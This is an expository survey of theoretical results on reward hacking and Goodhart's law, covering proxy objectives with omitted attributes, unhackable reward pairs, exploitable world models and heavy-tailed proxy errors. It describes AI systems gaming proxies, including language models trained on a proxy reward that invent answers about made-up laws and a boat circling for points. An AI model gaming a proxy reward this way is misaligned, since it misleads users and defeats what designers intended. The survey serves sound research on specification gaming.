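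One solution is to stop the optimizer from changing the omitted attributes. Proposition 2 assumes that they stay exactly at their starting values and that the proxy is the true utility function with those values filled in. The proxy and the true utility are then equal in every state the optimizer can reach, so raising one raises the other. This requires an optimizer that can leave unlisted attributes alone and a designer who has weighted the listed ones correctly. Even then, the optimizer may be unable to improve anything. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the recommender has spent its whole budget, so it can't increase revenue and engagement without reducing the other two attributes.

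The other solution is for a human to check the state at regular intervals and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. Checking isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case the optimizer does enormous damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny proxy gain before the next check. Switching the system off immediately then gives the best guaranteed result (Proposition 3).

Things improve if the optimizer is *efficient*, meaning that it doesn't disturb any attribute more than its proxy gain requires. Theorem 3 uses the *sensitivity* of an attribute, the extra utility per extra unit of cost:

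$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

If the proxy consists of the *J* attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities, weighted as people weight them, then any efficient change near the current state that increases the proxy also increases true utility. Proposition 4 extends this to a series of revised proxies, as long as the optimizer moves slowly enough to stay inside the neighbourhood where this holds until the next check.

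In the recommender example, with a sum of squares as the cost function, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1/(2sᵢ). At (1, 1, 7, 7) this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy was the right choice at that point. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, so Theorem 3's guarantee no longer applies, and further optimization of the same proxy starts to do harm.

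Proposition 5 combines the two escapes and gets a stronger result. At each check, the human builds a proxy from only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimizer holds the others fixed. Utility then converges to the best feasible value. From (1, 1, 7, 7), a proxy of revenue and diversity leads to (5, 1, 5, 7), with utility 18. A proxy of engagement and well-being then leads to (5, 5, 5, 5), with the optimal utility of 20.

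Theorem 2 therefore depends on the proxy staying fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that designers revise their objectives all the time, but these revisions may not meet the conditions of the proofs, and Neth doubts that they could. The designer would have to measure every attribute at some point and know how much each one matters at the margin, and a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

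Neth's more modest alternative is to optimize until things get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This no longer guarantees reaching the best state, or even improving on the starting one. Someone must still notice when true utility is falling, which is difficult if the effects are delayed or hard to measure, and people must be able to switch the system off.

### Under-investment in what nobody measures

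Economists studied a closely related problem decades earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) examined how to pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill what the tests covered.

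Their starkest result concerns a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful and helpful. A job done without any care is worth nothing. The contractor can move effort freely between speed and care. He will do some work without a bonus, and is happy to divide that work as the homeowner prefers. Any bonus for speed, however small, then moves all his effort to speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, with no bonus for speed.

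Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this to reward design. They suggest that designers of a self-driving car may need to reward speed less strongly than they could, because rewards for cooperative driving are much less reliable. The analogy is limited because the fixed wage works only if the contractor does useful work without a bonus. A reinforcement learner trained from scratch has no such tendency, though a language model pretrained on human text may have something like it.

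Holmstrom and Milgrom were looking for the best contract given what the employer can measure. Wang and Huang use the same framework to argue that gaming is inevitable. In their model, effort $e_i$ on dimension *i* produces quality $q_i$ with diminishing returns, and the designer values the weighted sum $\sum w_i q_i$. The evaluation covers *K* of the *N* dimensions and gives them reward weights $r_i$. The agent then behaves as if its own weights were

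$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here λ, strictly between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's values, which the agent has partly absorbed. The uncovered dimensions have the lowest ratio of agent's weight to designer's weight. Since total effort is limited, the agent puts less into them than the designer would, unless both would put in none. By Wang and Huang's Proposition 1, the total value also falls short of the best achievable.

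A small example illustrates the size of the loss. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, quality in each is the square root of effort, and the agent has 10 units of effort. The ideal split is 5 and 5, which is worth 4.47. If the evaluation covers one dimension with a reward weight of 1, and λ is one half, the agent splits its effort 8 and 2, which is worth 4.24, about 5 percent below the ideal. Even as λ approaches 1 and the agent abandons the uncovered dimension, the value only falls to 3.16.

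Falling short of the ideal is a much weaker kind of harm than the losses in Theorem 2. In the model, the designer can't end up worse off than with no agent, because zero effort produces a quality of zero, the minimum. With more resources, the agent also puts at least as much effort into every dimension, covered or not, so a more capable agent always leaves the designer better off. Wang and Huang describe a "capability trap", in which a stronger agent makes things worse by degrading the evaluation itself, but they offer it as a conjecture.

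#### Is it really inevitable?

Wang and Huang's finite-evaluation axiom requires the evaluation to produce fewer numbers than quality has dimensions (*N*). A single number equal to the designer's own weighted sum of all the qualities satisfies this axiom, since one is fewer than *N*. The agent's effort can respond to this number, and effort can be limited. But an agent that maximizes the number chooses the designer's ideal split of effort, so there is no distortion.

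They anticipate part of this objection, in the form of a proposal to give everything the agent does one overall score. They reply that a single score loses most of the information about the separate qualities and lets the agent optimize in only one direction. That is true, but one direction is enough if it is the right one. An optimizer needs to know which of two outcomes is better overall, and it can know that without recovering each quality separately.

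The distortion comes from the second line of the formula, which assumes that dimensions outside the evaluation earn no reward. This doesn't follow from the number of outputs an evaluator has. It is probably true of most real evaluators, but it is the first premise of the substitution argument, that proxies are imperfect. Presenting it as an axiom about finite evaluation makes the theorem appear to derive that premise from something nobody could deny.

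The fifth axiom, about tools, has the same problem. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that matter, so the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluation budget that grows more slowly covers a shrinking share of these dimensions. However, a check on the final result, such as a test that runs a whole program, can reflect many interactions that nobody listed. Wang and Huang also cite their Proposition 1 to infer that distortion grows as coverage shrinks, but the proposition establishes only that some distortion exists.

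#### A test with language models

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models by reinforcement learning against proxy reward models, networks that score answers. They used the average score of two stronger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. At the end of training, 41 to 66 percent of the proxy gain had no matching gain in quality. Quality levelled off instead of collapsing.

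Neither of the two proxies used in training rewarded correctness. When a user suggested a wrong answer, going along with it earned about the same proxy score as not doing so. Correctness was therefore an omitted attribute, and it declined somewhat. Accuracy on neutral factual questions fell in every combination of model and proxy, although under one proxy much of the drop came from models declining to answer. But the models became hardly any more likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion.

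The results for invented facts were different. When Wang and colleagues asked about made-up things, such as laws and novels, models trained on the proxy that favoured confident detail invented an answer 97 to 100 percent of the time. Models trained on the other proxy did so 17 to 30 percent of the time, much less often than before training.

The swap behind Theorem 1 suggests why. An omitted attribute falls when lowering it allows more of something the proxy rewards. One proxy rewarded confident detail, which conflicted with honesty about made-up laws, whereas giving in to a user's wrong suggestion earned nothing extra. Omitting an attribute may do little damage if the attribute doesn't compete with anything in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model rules this out by assuming that all attributes draw on one budget.

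This was also not the complete optimization that Theorem 2 requires. The training penalized drift from the original model, and Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling off to that penalty. In an exploratory run with a looser penalty, quality fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with tighter ones. This supports their explanation only weakly, because some of the main runs lost about as much.

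## Reward functions that cannot be hacked, and world models that cannot be exploited

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume that all valued attributes share one budget, and their worst case also assumes an optimizer that pushes the proxy to its limit. Skalse and colleagues assume neither. They consider any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and ask whether a policy change that raises the proxy reward could ever lower the true reward. The answer is nearly always yes, though this shows only that such a change is possible.

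### Hackable pairs and the cleaning robot

In symbols, two reward functions are a hackable pair if the policy set Π contains policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy and a true reward are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. Ties don't count as opposite rankings, so an unhackable proxy can score two policies equally even when one has a higher true reward.

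Some pairs of reward functions are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. Two *equivalent* reward functions rank all policies in the same order. A *trivial* reward function gives every policy the same value, so it never reverses another function's ranking, but it is also useless for training. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

Their example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns a fixed reward for each:

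| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Choices that the two rank in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

So a proxy can leave out a room, or ignore differences between rooms, and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a proxy can safely omit things that together matter less than anything it includes, but this is only a rough guide. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.1 for the bedroom and 0.9 for the kitchen. A proxy that omits only the kitchen passes their test, but it ranks the bedroom alone above the attic and kitchen together, even though the true reward is 1.1 for the bedroom and 1.9 for the other two.

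The "No" entries also assume that the robot doesn't choose at random. If it can flip a coin, it could clean the kitchen for certain and the attic only on heads. Under the proxy in the top row, this is worth 0.5, while cleaning only the attic is worth 1. Their true values are 1.5 and 1, so the pair is now hackable.

### Why randomizing removes the safe proxies

The proof is easiest for *non-stationary* policies, which can depend on the whole history, not just the current state. An agent using them can flip a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies, then follow the chosen one throughout. The proof considers any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set of all non-stationary policies.

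1. Some policy is best under both. To find it, take the policies that are best under the first reward function and pick the one that does best under the second. If any policy did better still under the second, unhackability would require it to do at least as well under the first, so it would already have been a candidate. In the same way, some policy is worst under both.
2. Let π_λ follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both of its values rise in a straight line from the minimum to the maximum.
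3. Any policy π therefore has the same first value as π_α for exactly one α, and the same second value as π_β for exactly one β.
4. If α were less than β, a policy π_δ with δ halfway between them would beat π under the first reward function and lose to it under the second. That would make the pair hackable. The same argument rules out α greater than β, so α = β.
5. Every policy is therefore equally far between worst and best under both reward functions, so they rank all policies identically.

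A *stationary* policy chooses actions based only on the current state, so its choices can't depend on the earlier coin flip. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway. An agent that flips a coin once to choose between "always go left" and "always go right" walks steadily in one direction, whereas a stationary policy with even odds at each step often reverses direction.

Their Theorem 1 proves the same conclusion for stationary policies and for much smaller policy sets. The set only has to *contain an open set*, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On any such set, two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent.

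This proof relies on a policy's value being linear in its visit counts, meaning that the value is a weighted sum of them. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, then policies with equal value lie on a flat surface. In the boat example, the visit counts can vary in only two dimensions, so these surfaces are straight lines in a plane. Each policy lies on one line of policies that earn the same number of points in the game and on another line of policies that do equally well on the true objective.

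If the two lines of equal value are different, they cross and divide the neighbourhood into four wedges. In one wedge the proxy is higher and the true value is lower than at the crossing point, so any policy there makes the pair of reward functions hackable. Because the set of policies is open, it contains policies in all four wedges. The pair can avoid being hackable only if the lines coincide and both values increase in the same direction. Since each function's lines of equal value are parallel, the two functions then rank all policies the same way, including those outside the neighbourhood.

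### How rare the exceptions are

The paper's abstract describes this result slightly wrongly. According to the abstract, a pair is unhackable on the full set of stochastic policies only if one of the two reward functions is constant. This leaves out equivalent pairs, which the theorem allows, such as a reward function and its double, which rank policies identically. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give roughly the other half of the result, that an unhackable proxy must equal the true reward up to scaling. This leaves out trivial rewards and some equivalent ones.

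Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which changes to a reward function preserve the order of all policies. There are three, which can also be combined:

- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*.
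- **S′-redistribution** moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the average.

Potential shaping can change a reward function a lot without affecting any ranking. If Φ is 10 in the lagoon and 0 on the course, the boat gets a bonus of 9 for turning into the lagoon, but loses 1 for every step of circling there and 10 for leaving. If it circles forever, the discounted penalties add up to 9 and cancel the bonus.

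Such exceptions are rare in the sense that a proxy drawn at random from all possible reward functions has probability zero of being one. The boat's reward function consists of four numbers, one for each action in each state. Potential shaping can vary these numbers in two dimensions and scaling adds a third, so the equivalents of the true reward form a three-dimensional slice of a four-dimensional space. But judging how bad a proxy is requires knowing how far off it is, since a ruler measurement also has probability zero of being exactly right and is still useful.

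The theorem still applies under two natural restrictions on the policy set. The first keeps only policies whose proxy value is within some ε of the best, on the grounds that a competent learner won't end up with the others. The second keeps only nearly deterministic policies, which in every state take some action with probability at least δ, for some fixed δ below 1. Both restricted sets still contain an open set, which is enough for the theorem to apply by Corollary 2.

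### Finite policy sets

A finite policy set, such as the set of all deterministic policies, may contain no policy in the dangerous wedge. According to Theorem 2 in the original paper, every finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative. This reverses every strict preference between policies, and each preference must pass through a tie before it reverses. The proxy is the reward function at the first tie. It gives equal value to some policies that the true reward distinguishes, but it reverses none of the true reward's preferences.

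*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, every reward function ranks the policies in order along the line, ranks them in reverse, or ties them all. The first tie is therefore between all the policies, which makes the proxy trivial. The three boat policies tabulated earlier fail the condition because one lies exactly halfway between the other two. Any set of just two policies also fails it, since two points always lie on a line. The correction is small, and larger policy sets will usually satisfy the condition.

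Theorem 2 guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but not that the designer's proxy is one. Finding one could require knowing the true reward, which the designer couldn't write down.

One practical approach is to make the set of relevant policies very small. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that trains a policy on a proxy, collects preferences between its behaviour and a reference policy's, uses them to learn a correction to the proxy, and repeats. Once the trained policy stops changing, it is provably at least as good as the reference policy, though the proof makes strong assumptions, including noiseless preferences. The repaired proxy and the true reward are then unhackable on the set of those two policies.

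This guarantee doesn't extend to whatever policies later training might produce. In the insulin-dosing simulator, a repaired reward function produced near-optimal performance at first, but true performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

### How little hackability implies

Consider an environment with one state and three actions. The true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0.49 and 0. In the table, each value is the average reward per step:

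| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take action 2 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Take action 1 with probability 49.5%, otherwise action 3 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Always take action 3 | 0 | 0 |

Always taking action 2 scores higher than the mixed policy on the true reward but lower on the proxy, so the pair is hackable. Yet a perfect optimizer of this proxy always takes action 1, which is the best possible behaviour.

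A weaker optimizer wouldn't do much damage either. The true value of any policy exceeds its proxy value by 0.01 times the probability of action 2, so raising the proxy can't lower the true value by 0.01 or more. Corollary 2 still applies, so some pairs are misranked even among policies that score within 0.01 of the proxy's maximum, but all those policies have a true value of at least 0.99.

The disagreements are also uncommon. If you pick two mixes of the three actions uniformly at random, the two reward functions rank them in opposite orders with a probability of exactly 1 in 300. Skalse and colleagues suggest refinements along these lines, such as ignoring small losses or counting the misranked policies. They note that counting requires an assumption about which policies training is likely to reach.

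Hackability is a yes-or-no property, but a distance between reward functions can measure how bad a proxy is. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of such distances. Each one removes the effects of potential shaping and S′-redistribution, rescales both reward functions to a standard size, and measures how far apart they are. The distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimizing one reward function instead of the other. In one version, which uses a uniformly random policy as the baseline and Euclidean length, two reward functions have distance 0 if they rank policies identically and distance 2 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. Although the proxies in the three-action and boat examples are both hackable, the first is a good proxy by this measure, at about 0.012 from the true reward, and the boat's points are a bad one, at about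 1.47.

Theorems can replace the record only if they show that optimization leads to gaming, and proving that a proxy is hackable doesn't show this. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that understanding when hacking happens and how bad it gets will take extensive empirical work. They also note that their definition treats the true reward and the proxy symmetrically, so a proxy can count as hackable because it gives excellent behaviour a low score. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward undervalues one.

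Elsewhere in the paper they make the stronger claim that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimized. The three-action example is a counterexample to that inference, because its proxy is hackable but safe to optimize. How often hackable proxies do real harm has to be measured, and the section on when optimizing a proxy begins to reduce the true reward covers this.

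#### A definition closer to actual harm

Laidlaw and colleagues call the condition for unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and define hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking happens if optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved.

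This definition separates the two examples. Suppose the base policy chooses every action at random. In the three-action environment, this policy has a true value of 0.5, and optimizing the proxy raises the true value to 1, so there is no hacking. In the boat example, the random policy has a true value of 2.75, and its points have a correlation of about 0.21 with the true reward. Optimizing the points sends the boat into the lagoon, where its true value is 0, so this is hacking. But under the new definition, finding out whether a proxy is hackable requires running the optimizer or predicting what it will do.

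#### Errors that help

The effect of an error in the proxy also depends on how the system learns. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, the usual family of reinforcement learning methods for language models, in a simplified setting with a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple kind of policy. An output's own contribution to each update is proportional to its current probability, so errors about outputs that the model almost never produces have little effect unless training is very long.

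Some errors even speed up learning. Shang and colleagues prove that when a mediocre output starts out more likely than the best one, training on the true reward can get stuck near the mediocre output for arbitrarily long. A proxy that scores the mediocre output below its true reward steers the policy away from it, so the true reward can rise faster. The error of 0.01 in the three-action example helps in this way if the learner starts out taking action 1 least often, but it is too small to make much difference.

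### The same question for world models

A *world model* is a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after each action. A planner can test policies in the model and use the one that does best. Even with a perfect reward function, the planner may find a policy that works only in the simulator, much as Sims's evolved creatures swam by exploiting errors in the simulated physics.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies Skalse and colleagues' question to such planners. It keeps the reward function fixed and compares the transition probabilities in the model with those in reality. The two sets of probabilities are *exploitable* if some policy is better than another in the model but worse in reality. This definition seems to differ from that of hackability by only one word, so it is a good test of whether a theorem about proxies also applies to a different kind of system.

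The coin-flip proof for non-stationary policies carries over unchanged. The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't, because a policy's value is linear in the reward function but not in the transition probabilities. For example, if the racing boat has some chance of drifting into the lagoon at each step and never getting out, always racing is worth 10 when that chance is 0 and 3.57 when it is 0.2. If value were linear, a chance of 0.1 would give the midpoint, 6.79, but the actual value is 5.26.

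The replacement proof uses gradients instead. With finitely many states and actions, the value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so it changes smoothly. At any policy inside the open set, compare the direction in which value rises fastest in the model with the direction in which it rises fastest in reality:

- If the two directions differ, there is some small change to the policy that improves it in the model and makes it worse in reality. This gives an exploitable pair.
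- If they are the same at every policy in the open set, a rigidity property of these ratios extends the agreement to all policies. The model and reality then rank every policy identically.

So on any policy set that contains an open set, every non-trivial world model that isn't equivalent to reality is exploitable. Restricting the set to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies again doesn't prevent this. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 follows as a special case, because the new argument applies to any two value functions, whether they differ in their rewards or their transitions.

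The guarantee for finite policy sets doesn't extend to world models. Its proof changed a reward function into its own negative, but a transition model has no negative because probabilities can't be below zero. The paper also gives a counterexample with two states, in each of which one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and the third does so in only one of the states. The policies rank in the same order whatever the transition probabilities are, so no unexploitable world model can rank them differently.

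All world models are equivalent in the three-policy counterexample, so a planner choosing among those policies can't be misled. The counterexample therefore doesn't support the claim in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* that exploitation persists in finite policy sets. It shows that an interesting safe model isn't guaranteed to exist when the policy set is finite. Whether a clean condition could restore that guarantee is an open question.

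This result gives the substitution argument mixed support. The prediction that Skalse and colleagues' theorem would suggest for planners was correct on large policy sets, but establishing it required a new proof, and the finite-set result did not carry over. The part that did carry over shows only that a misranked pair exists, and it has all the weaknesses of the three-action example. World models are also a candidate for the core of a successor to deep learning, a possibility that belongs in the section comparing the assumptions.

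### How far ahead a planner can safely look

The paper then relaxes the definition to get a result about size. Two transition models are *ε-exploitable* if, for some pair of policies, each model prefers a different policy by more than ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. The *effective horizon* 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. No policy set allows ε-exploitation as long as the effective horizon is at most

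$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, for example, the safe horizon is 11 steps. The bound is tight, so beyond this horizon ε-exploitation happens in some environments.

The tight case is a simple one. An agent earns 1 per step while it stays in a working state. One action always keeps it there, and the other has a probability δ of dropping it into a dead end that pays nothing. The world model has the two actions the wrong way round, so the planner picks the risky one. How much this costs depends on the horizon:

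| Model error δ | Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Best possible value | Value lost by the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 49.7 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 0.98 |

With a model error of 1 percent, a short-sighted planner loses about a twelfth of the possible value and a far-sighted one loses about half. A planner needs a model about a hundred times as accurate to look ten times as far ahead with about the same absolute loss.

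Errors in the reward function build up more slowly than errors in the world model. If the proxy is never off by more than 0.01 per step, a policy's proxy value and true value can differ by at most 0.1 over an effective horizon of 10 and by at most 1 over a horizon of 100. Someone relying on intuitions from imperfect rewards would therefore badly underestimate the risk of planning far ahead with a slightly wrong world model.

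Using the safe horizon requires a value for δ, and the theorem doesn't supply one. δ is the worst prediction error over every state and action, including those that hardly appear in the training data, so measuring the average error isn't enough. If the model predicts scores that are too high in those rare states, a planner that searches for high scores may well head for them.

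## Extreme errors in the proxy and whether optimization still helps

Picking the options that score highest on an imperfect measure can mean picking those with the largest errors, as can happen when a planner uses a slightly wrong world model. One group of theorems identifies when this happens. These theorems don't assume a learning algorithm, and several predict that optimization will succeed.

These theorems treat optimization as selection. Each option, such as a plan or a trained network, has a true value *G*, a proxy score *M*, and an error ξ, which is the difference between the two:

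$$M = G + \xi$$

The theorems describe what happens to E[G | M > m], the average true value *G* of the options whose proxy score *M* exceeds a threshold *m*, as the threshold rises. They make assumptions about how *G* and the error ξ are distributed. The equation *M* = *G* + ξ adds no assumption, since any proxy differs from the true value by some error.

If a proxy's error is noise of roughly constant size that is unrelated to the true value, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional case, higher scores still tend to bring higher true value. According to *Constructing Goodhart*, you should therefore maximize such a proxy as hard as you can. The exceptions depend on how common extreme errors are.

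### Light and heavy tails

The *tail* of a random variable ξ's distribution is the probability that ξ exceeds *x*, for large *x*. A *heavy* tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so e^{tx} P(ξ > x) goes to infinity for every positive *t*. Power laws such as P(ξ > x) = 1/x³ are heavy-tailed. All other tails are *light*, including those of the normal and exponential distributions.

To see why this matters, suppose that half of the options are good (*G* = 1), half are bad (*G* = 0), and the errors are independent of *G*. A good option passes the threshold if its error exceeds *m* − 1, while a bad one needs an error above *m*. The table shows how many times likelier a good option is to pass:

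| Error distribution | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 | Threshold 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation 1) | 110 | 15,000 | about 10⁴³ |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law (1/x³) | 1.95 | 1.37 | 1.03 |

With normal errors, a high enough threshold removes practically all the bad options. With exponential errors, good options make up about 73 percent of those that pass, however high the threshold. With power-law errors, an extreme score gives almost no information about the option, and the share of good ones falls back toward half as the threshold rises.

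Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that, under mild conditions, this three-way pattern holds for any bounded *G* with independent errors. They study *best-of-N* (drawing *N* options and keeping the one with the highest proxy score), which has the same limits as a rising threshold.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had already worked out several cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. When *G* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average *G* levels off at about 0.9 if the average error is 0.1, and at 0.58 if it is 1. With power-law errors, the average *G* rises at first, then falls back towards 0.5, its value without selection.

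In the power-law case, *G* and *M* even become negatively correlated among the selected options. A bad option needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, and the larger the error needed, the more a power-law error tends to exceed it. Bad options that pass therefore typically end up further above the threshold than good ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from this. If the correlation between proxy and true value is ρ over all options, problems can start once the selected fraction falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1). For a correlation of 0.99, that is the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

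But the rule doesn't apply to all heavy-tailed errors. When *G* also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If *G* has the heavier tail, the correlation goes to 1 and the proxy improves as optimization increases. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation still turns negative eventually, but in one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples this happens only when the optimizer selects about one option in four million.

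Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general versions for independent errors:

- **Theorem 5:** if the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the tail of *G* is sufficiently lighter, the average *G* returns to its value without selection.
- **Theorem 6:** if the tail of the error shrinks faster than any exponential, and *G* has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average *G* grows without limit.

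Theorem 5 also applies to a puzzle that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. Their numerical calculations with log-normal errors suggested that the average *G* rises, falls and then rises again. Log-normal errors meet the conditions of Theorem 5, so any second rise must be temporary.

### Four outcomes, and a Gaussian example

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of *G*. They distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises:

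| Outcome | Average *G* | Correlation of *G* with *M* among selected options |
|---|---|---|
| None | Goes to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Goes to its maximum | Goes to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Any |
| Strong | Goes to its minimum | Any |

The names are confusing because El-Mhamdi and Hoang had defined "weak" and "strong" by the correlation, and Maier and colleagues follow that older usage. For example, a bounded *G* with independent power-law errors is "strong" in the 2024 sense because the correlation turns negative, but only "weak" in the 2025 sense because the average *G* returns to its starting point rather than falling to its minimum. Kwa and colleagues call the same outcome "catastrophic". From here on, "weak" and "strong" have their 2025 meanings.

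The Gaussian case has simple formulas. Let *G* and ξ be jointly normal with mean 0, variances *a* and *b*, and covariance *c*. For large *m*, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Corr}(G, M \mid M > m) \approx \frac{(a+c)\sqrt{a+b+2c}}{m\sqrt{ab-c^2}}$$

The coefficient of *m* in the first formula is the covariance of *G* with *M* divided by the variance of *M*. This is the slope of the least-squares regression line of *G* on *M*, so extreme options follow the same trend as ordinary ones.

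Suppose that *G* has variance 4, the error has variance 1, and their covariance is zero. Then the average *G* grows as 0.8*m*, while the correlation falls as about 4.47/*m*. These are approximations for large *m*, and the table gives exact values:

| Threshold | Share of options selected | Average *G* | Correlation of *G* with *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.3 percent | 4.6 | 0.54 |
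| 10 | 1 in 260,000 | 8.4 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 1 in 5 quintillion | 16.2 | 0.21 |

This is the benign outcome. The proxy is a poor guide to which of the options scoring above 20 is best, but all of them are likely to be excellent, so the falling correlation is not a sign of gaming. Strictly, the example also fits the definition of "none", since the correlation is positive at every threshold. The two categories are distinct only if "none" requires the correlation to stay above some fixed positive level.

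Now suppose that *G* has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5. The coefficient becomes (1 − 1.5)/(1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25, so the average *G* falls without limit as the threshold rises. However, nobody would have chosen this proxy, because its correlation with *G* over all options is already −0.35. In the Gaussian model, optimization can't turn a helpful proxy into a harmful one, because the coefficient has the same sign at every threshold.

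Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude the second example by assuming that the variance of *G*, *a*, is larger than the variance of the error, *b*. The covariance *c* can't exceed √(ab) in size, and √(ab) is less than *a* under this assumption, so *a* + *c* is always above zero and the average *G* must rise with the proxy. The assumption is stricter than necessary, because any Gaussian proxy with *a* + *c* above zero has a positive slope, including a very noisy one with independent errors.

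### Errors that depend on the true value

Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example starts with an equally good proxy and ends in disaster. *G* follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The error has a power-law tail, and it depends on *G* in such a way that better options have smaller errors:

$$P(\xi > x \mid G) = \exp\left(-G\left[(x/\eta)^{b-1} - 1\right]\right) \quad\text{for } x \ge \eta$$

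Here η is the smallest possible error, and a larger *b* makes the tail lighter (*b* is no longer a variance). With η = 1 and *b* = 5, the correlation between *G* and *M* over all options is 0.88, almost the same as in the first Gaussian example. In both examples, *G* has a larger variance than the error, and the average *G* at a threshold of 5 is 4.6. At a threshold of 10, the average is 5.6 here and 8.4 in the Gaussian example. At 20, it is 0.02 here and 16.2 in the Gaussian example.

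This happens because an extreme score can come from either a very high *G* or a very large error, and a very high *G* is far rarer. Very large errors happen almost only to options with *G* close to zero, the minimum, so those options come to make up most of the selection as the threshold rises. This is the strong outcome. Checking the proxy on ordinary options, or even on the top 2 percent, would have given no warning of it.

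Majka and El-Mhamdi find it notable that the average *G* falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, but this is true only when comparing equal thresholds, not equal fractions of options selected. For high thresholds, the average *G* falls as (η/m)^{b−1}, which shrinks faster for larger *b*. This is also approximately the fraction of options above the threshold, so in the limit, an optimizer that selects one option in a billion gets an average *G* of about one billionth, whatever *b* is.

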